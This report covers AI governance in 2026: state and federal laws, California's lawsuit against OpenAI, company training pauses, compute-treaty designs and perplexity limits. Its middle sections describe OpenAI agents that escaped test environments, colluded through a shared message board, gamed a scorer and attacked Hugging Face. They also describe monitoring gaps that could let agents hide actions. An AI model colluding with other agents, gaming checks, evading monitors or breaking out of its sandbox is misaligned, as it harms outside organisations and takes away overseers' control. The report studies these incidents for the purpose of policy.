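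The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage Zvi quotes with approval. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation. Bullock proposes testing his sincerity by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

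### Did the laws catch the agents?

California's law and the EU's rules on large models were both in force when OpenAI's agents went out of control in the summer of 2026, but neither prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The EU rules apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test in the United States.

SB 53 may not have required a report. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was killed or hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so a court might have to decide whether the exclusion applied.

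New bills can have the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the attack, two days after OpenAI disclosed it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill as written might therefore not apply to that breach.

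An earlier breach stayed hidden for longer. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government did not hear of it until September, the Australian magazine *Information Age* reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was about six times California's 15-day limit for reports, but those reports go to Californian officials, not to a foreign government whose computers an agent has entered.

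Ordinary data-breach laws don't fit such a case well either. They usually require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach, because lawmakers assumed the intruder would be a criminal who would not come forward. Here the intruder belonged to a company that could have told the victim directly. A rule that developers must promptly notify anyone their agents have harmed would cost developers little, and would not require pausing development or testing whether a model was safe. It would not help with intrusions that the developer had failed to notice.

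### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and a general power to end public nuisances. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight, in an environment with flaws they could exploit. He also accuses the company of misleading people about its precautions.

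According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If that is true, it supports regulating the whole industry more than it supports dropping the case.

Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI then told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. It had voluntarily disclosed only 27. Bonta's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered some detailed questions, so the full number may be higher.

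The penalty is less certain. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. Courts can instead count each person a company misled as a violation, which could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and wants court orders to end the practices. Those orders could matter more than the money, because a judge might set binding conditions for how OpenAI tests its agents.

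Supporters of regulation can point out that California acted against the company within four months, using laws written without AI in mind. Opponents of new laws may conclude from the same case that the existing ones are enough, while those who want a halt will note that the state acted only after the agents had attacked and has not yet proved anything in court. Existing laws can punish some failures, but a lawsuit cannot help after an accident that leaves nobody able to sue.

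### Whether any law has slowed training

There is no good evidence that any AI law has slowed frontier training. According to Freedom Bunker, Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while the European and Californian rules were both in force. The models might have come sooner without these rules, and because the rules cover every leading American developer, there is no similar group for comparison. But writing the safety framework they require costs very little compared with a frontier training run, so any delay has probably been small.

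The US government's strongest intervention in AI so far used export controls rather than an AI law. On 12 June 2026, the government made Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models, and it lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that customers got the models back the next day. The order stopped people from using finished models for nearly three weeks but did not ban training new ones.

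The episode shows that the federal government can stop a product within days when it wants to, despite Trump's dislike of regulation. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what his administration already does. A statute could add published criteria and some protection against political favouritism. Amodei has asked for both, and a company facing a sudden order would want them. A statute could also reduce the government's power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's October draft might have made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. Under that draft, officials would probably have needed a judge's permission to repeat the June suspension.

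## What happened when AI companies slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some training in 2026, although no law made any AI company stop training a model that year. The slowdowns were short, and each company set its own terms. Even so, they provide more direct evidence of what frontier developers do with extra time, and of how much time a slowdown gains, than any historical parallel does.

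### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible in 30–40% of cases. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened next, and reported it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

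Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they could produce the right answers without doing the exercises. However, they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each agent's work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they worked together to fool the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

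The agents' readiness to join in was more alarming than the damage, which was small. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own exercises. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they took orders from each other.

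Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that several had similar problems. Between late July and mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, though Google did so only after a newspaper asked. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says OpenAI's models had been sharing a message board for months before the company noticed, which made many people doubt how well it supervised them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

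The investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they saw. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises the company for dictating the terms and limiting the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and repairs. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read in full. They searched them using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad account is probably sound because many of the agents' own messages support it, but some details may be wrong.

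### Five partial slowdowns

Companies train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of data. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the company's software rewards good results. OpenAI's pauses interrupted reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pretraining.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | Length | Who could check |
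|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and services for software developers | 11 days | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, training delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, from November to January | Evaluators inside the company, in principle |
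| Anthropic, release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | No end date | Anyone can see whether a model is on sale |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Research with older models | 14 days per model, as a trial | Evaluators inside the company, in principle |

### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research data centres wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to slow Astra's development until it had stronger safeguards, as its own safety framework required.

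OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The company had spent the time hardening its research computers and extending its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity.

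Monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 units of compute for every 100 spent running models. With a fixed number of chips, it can therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work, which over a year is equivalent to stopping that work for two months. Huamani reports that Altman has said monitoring and safety cases have significant costs and that pacing is well worth it.

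Astra was on sale by 11 September, within five weeks of the warning about its hacking ability and despite outside testers' doubts about its safety. The August slowdown allowed time for better security but kept Astra, the model that prompted it, off the market only briefly.

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The company had missed the earlier message boards for months, so its monitoring had improved, but its barriers had failed again. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more work on alignment. It had already penalised this kind of escape in the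 old run, so a penalty alone was not enough to prevent it.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, and said it had found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use. These repairs are part of an answer to Patel's question about what a pause would be for.

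OpenAI disclosed its training pause on 25 September, five days after it began. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

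OpenAI also judged for itself when to restart. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September, OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its persistence in completing tasks raised the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the paper described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and training restarted three days later.

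Later pauses should at least be easier to carry out. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Anthropic's delays

In August Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused some non-essential training. Amodei announced the larger delays on 30 November. He said that no security incident had prompted them and that Anthropic would postpone training again if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

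Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Many of the issues may have been minor, but the total supports Christiano's view that companies need to prepare before they can safely hold on to a dangerous model.

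Anthropic plans to keep the hold on general release until it has better filters against misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones. The 14-day waiting period covers the internal use of a new model to speed up AI development, which a hold on release does not restrict.

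Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. They could in principle confirm that staff obey the waiting period. OpenAI has committed to admitting such evaluators too. For now, most details of Anthropic's delays come from Amodei's own essay.

### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's simulations, the delay to Anthropic's pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The simulations model a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI. Some inputs are uncertain, such as how much AI already helps researchers, so the group considers a wide range of possibilities and reports the middle result. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

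Delaying one training run by six weeks can delay research as a whole by much less, because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January will use whatever they discover. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would have made research 6% faster. In 42 days without it, the researchers would do the work that would have taken them about 39.6 days with it, a loss of 2.4 days.

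A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to the feedback loop itself. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, if a company kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants in law, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

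Waiting to use new models slows research more when AI is improving faster. If AI's contribution to research doubled every year, researchers limited to models at least 14 days old would have about 97% of the help the newest model could give them, and those limited to models at least 75 days old would have about 87%. If it doubled every two months, those figures would fall to about 85% and 43%. This is probably why the simulated delays grow between the first milestone and the second, when AI is doing most of the research.

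The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's trial covers only models that "advance the frontier", so a company under that kind of rule could make many small improvements without having to wait. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does. But the reason for the small first figure doesn't depend on the group's politics, since anyone who thinks research can continue without the new model should expect a short delay.

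Lifland did not estimate how much progress OpenAI lost during its September pause. OpenAI probably lost more per day than Anthropic did during its delay, because OpenAI also stopped using its best models with tools internally. Even if all its frontier research had stopped, OpenAI would have lost only about 11 days.

None of these numbers measures safety. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk considerably while barely postponing dangerous capabilities. A company could also delay its models for a year without reducing risk.

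### What the rivals did

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can be substantial even if research loses only a few days, since customers may have to wait the full six weeks for the new model and could buy a competitor's in the meantime.

Google kept releasing models, including the four Gemini 4 models of October and November, although Hassabis had backed Amodei's plan. A company can therefore support pacing in principle without visibly slowing its own releases. The releases are not evidence that Google overtook its rivals because they had paused, since Google had presumably begun training the models well before then, and OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October.

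Meta had openly declined to join a slowdown. One of Zuckerberg's reasons was that companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. The incidents of that summer, one of them at Meta, suggest the threat of liability was not enough. It may still have helped persuade companies to improve security after the incidents came to light.

OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026). The company now wants every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, partly so that careful companies don't lose business.

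Some proposals would have rivals check one another. Musk suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they have the expertise to find problems and a reason to report them. Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Either arrangement might make companies more confident that their rivals were being careful, and Fudenberg and Koh found that such confidence could sustain pacing. But both would bring competitors together to decide when products may go on sale.

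### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Such an agreement could hurt subscribers, who might pay the same price for a weaker model while the companies saved money on training. But a company is usually allowed to slow down on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The subscribers would therefore need evidence of an agreement, and public statements in favour of the same idea are weak evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and stopped different things, which looks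 more like separate decisions than a joint plan.

The law is a bigger obstacle to the coordinated limits that Amodei wants next. In his September essay, he acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, since companies can share a method for containing agents without agreeing on when to release their next models. Agreeing to limit the speed of progress carries much more legal risk than sharing such a method.

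In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell companies which safety information they may share, but it would protect them less reliably than a law that set the same limit for everybody. Under such a law, companies would not need an agreement.

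### Whether slowing down was good business

At a staff meeting in September, when OpenAI was short of compute, Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Less training could have freed chips for paying customers, and a joint pause would have kept rivals from gaining while OpenAI caught up with demand.

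This suspicion fits the talk of a joint pause better than it fits OpenAI's own pauses. The company disclosed the August pause before Astra went on sale, so demand for Astra can't explain it. The September pause began after a particular escape and ended 11 days later, and OpenAI spent at least some of that time finding and fixing weaknesses. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to improve security, since another attack on an outside company could lead to lawsuits and drive away customers.

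Anthropic announced its delays 11 days after its shares began trading, following a share sale that raised a record $81 billion. The timing doesn't reveal much about its motive. Waiting until after the sale kept bad news about the next model from affecting it, but announcing the delays earlier would have made more sense if Anthropic had wanted to use them to impress investors. Amodei says holding models back has caused "costly delays", but outsiders would need the company's accounts and plans to judge how costly.

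A security repair is just as useful when a company has commercial motives for making it, but those motives matter when predicting whether the company will slow down again. A company that pauses because it is short of chips may lose interest in pausing once its next data centre opens.

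## Whether a halt could be enforced and agreed

Companies that slow down by choice can speed up again, so a government that wanted a lasting halt would have to make companies stop and check that they had. It would also need other governments to join, or the work could move abroad.

Most plans for enforcing a halt start with compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and hard to make. The idea once had industry support. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested tracking compute and setting up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also raised the possibility of a yearly limit on how fast frontier models gain capability.

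Two later plans fill in much of the detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that combines chip controls, tracking and law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. Both groups of authors want a halt. One of the first plan's authors works for PauseAI, and the second plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

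### From the threshold to the penalty

Put together, the two plans would work roughly like this:

1. Governments set a threshold. The draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither.
2. They register the chips. Factories record every new AI chip, and sellers check who is buying. Intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.
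3. They gather the chips in monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing, and above all whether they are running an existing model or training a new one.
5. Governments punish breaches. Companies face fines or lose their chips. Countries face sanctions, and the treaty's members may take further steps to disrupt a project that is heading for superintelligence.

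The ban would cover training runs that use far less compute than today's largest. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could do only limited further training on them.

The treaty's 16-chip threshold reflects how long a small cluster would need for a large training run. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 15 days to do 10²² calculations and about four years to do 10²⁴. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned one would take years. Ten such clusters working together could finish the banned run in about five months if the connections between them didn't slow them down. The treaty forbids linking clusters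 in this way, but inspectors could enforce that rule only if they found the clusters.

Checking how people use the chips is harder than counting them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is working on, so the company keeps its secrets. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also like chips that stop after a set number of calculations unless a regulator renews their licence. They admit that some of this hardware is not ready. Until the hardware is ready, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with constant physical access.

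### The same model with fewer chips

The main weakness of a compute limit is that better methods keep reducing the compute a model needs, which also made Barnett doubt an indefinite halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. A legal cluster of 16 H100s could then train it in about two weeks without anyone's approval. To keep the same control over capability, governments would have to lower the limit on private clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

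Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. Another invention with the same effect could use up nearly two years of the treaty's safety margin almost at once.

Existing law already provides evidence of this problem. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than that, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

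Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly lower the threshold. Whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less compute, the panel could use the difference to estimate how much to lower it. This is sensible, but each reduction would come late, because the more efficient method would already exist and might be public. Each reduction would also bring more universities and small companies under supervision.

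The draft treaty would also restrict research. Members would forbid work that makes general AI models more capable or that helps people evade inspection, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Anyone training a medium-sized model could use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative.

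A long halt would probably need limits on research as well as on compute, which would make it much more intrusive than a rule about data centres. A government can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city more easily than it can detect work on a new idea. Researchers would still need chips to test whether a new method worked at a large scale, so the limits on compute would help enforce the limits on research.

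The plan has also become weaker since November 2025. Scher and colleagues warned that the halt had to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI development, because after that point governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Models now write most of the code at the leading companies. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore probably have to restrict some uses of today's models, something the draft treaty was designed to avoid.

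### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that takes better methods into account. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. If a model gave the correct next piece a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. The model's score is the average loss over the whole text, and a lower score is better.

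GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, meaning it gave the right answer a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, even though the steps between scores look small. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

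Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the wider case for limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures. But he pointed out that loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with Anthropic's scores for their overall capability.

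| OpenAI model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's score would have let through nearly all the progress of those years. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

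Kaplan also argues that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, with almost no downside. He adds that they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

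Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise think a developer could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They prefer a perplexity limit to a promise to write a safety case because the limit at least involves a definite number, but they rank it below other pacing proposals.

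Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains outside pretraining, and he never proposed using it alone. A compute limit can count reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit misses, but it doesn't account for better methods. A perplexity limit does, if the methods improve pretraining. Compute also leaves physical traces that an inspector can check. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, so no outsider can repeat the test. An inspector could test every company's models on the same secret text, but the companies would have to hand over their models, and differences in how the models split text into tokens would make the scores harder to compare.

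Kaplan would add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measure what people fear more directly, but they again require judging each model, which a simple limit was supposed to avoid.

### Machinery that strict rules need too

Much of this apparatus would be needed even if nobody wanted a halt. Belfield shows how ordinary regulation, in which companies notify the government before a frontier training run, could grow into advance approval, regular reports on data centres and eventually inspections. He would allow only companies that accept oversight to buy large numbers of advanced chips. Without a chip registry, a licensing system would depend on companies to apply honestly.

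A halt would need more reliable enforcement than licensing does. If one company evades a licensing rule and trains an ordinary frontier model, the regulator will still have examined similar models from other companies. Under a long halt, one hidden project could end up with the most capable model in the world. Licensing also gives companies more reason to cooperate, because they can lose permission to build their next model, whereas under a halt they could lose only permission to run their existing ones.

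A government could build the registry and train the inspectors before deciding which policy to use them for. Krueger proposes dismantling the chips, which neither plan would do. Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling them might give other countries a decade or more to react to a breach, but they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### How the halt would end

The draft treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under international supervision. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

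In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for guidance in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily countries could verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the only condition he grades as highly accurate, but countries could argue about whether researchers had made enough. An absence of AI accidents is easier to verify, but accidents with limited models reveal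 little about unlimited ones, and somebody who wanted the halt to continue could stage an accident.

He therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on its proposals by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits for two years or let them lapse.

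The expiry date addresses Barnett's worry about a halt that never ends, but it also gives a country that wants to race a reason to reject every proposal until the halt expires. Finke also assumes a limit on compute alone. If methods kept improving threefold a year, developers would get 243 times as much out of the permitted compute after five years.

Members could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened them. Finke chose that period because builders have completed a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began building one. That reasoning fits an outsider starting from nothing, but a member that already had data centres full of chips could start training the day its notice ran out. The other members would have had four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare to race.

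### Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, has asked for a halt. At the UN in September 2026, US officials rejected both a pause and new global controls, while China defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology. When Trump signed the White House accord a week later, he said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). China has been warmer towards international institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but it presented this as a way to share the technology, not to stop it.

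Since then both countries have moved to protect their technology from each other. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To comply, the owners of those data centres have to know who their customers are, which is also one of the first things a compute treaty would need. But the rule is meant to hold China back, so China is unlikely to see it as a step towards a joint limit.

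The United States and China have made one small agreement on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check that the other is keeping to the agreement.

Many Americans who favour slowing down say the United States should first extend its lead over China. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that no lead will ever feel sufficient, because each new report of Chinese progress, however misleading, revives the fear of losing.

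The answer depends partly on what China would do if American companies slowed down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that a US pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current gap at six to seven months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not train on American models' answers or reuse methods that American companies had already proved. Chinese progress would therefore slow too if there were fewer new American models to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could probably restrict its companies' compute or delay their releases without losing its lead. This is a good argument for modest pacing without a treaty, but a much weaker one for stopping alone for several years.

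### What nuclear inspectors could count

Supporters of a treaty often point to nuclear arms control, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to while each aimed thousands of warheads at the other. They chose limits they could check and left out what was too difficult to check. Their first agreements on long-range missiles, in 1972, restricted launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the inside of a missile. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Regular inspections on each other's territory began only after a treaty in 1987. The test ban of 1963 did not cover underground explosions, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell them from earthquakes.

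The IAEA's inspectors keep account of nuclear material, which is useful because producing uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large, specialised plants. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until after the Gulf War of 1991.

AI chips have some of the same advantages for enforcement as nuclear technology, and in one respect they are easier to control. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also visible from space.

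An AI halt would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Satellite images show roughly what inspectors need to know about a missile silo, but they can't show whether the chips in a data centre are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. A new idea could also make an AI model ten times more powerful, which doesn't happen with missiles. Imperfect inspection was good enough for nuclear weapons because a few hidden warheads changed little when each side had thousands. Scher and colleagues fear that a single hidden project could produce superintelligence, which would require almost perfect inspection.

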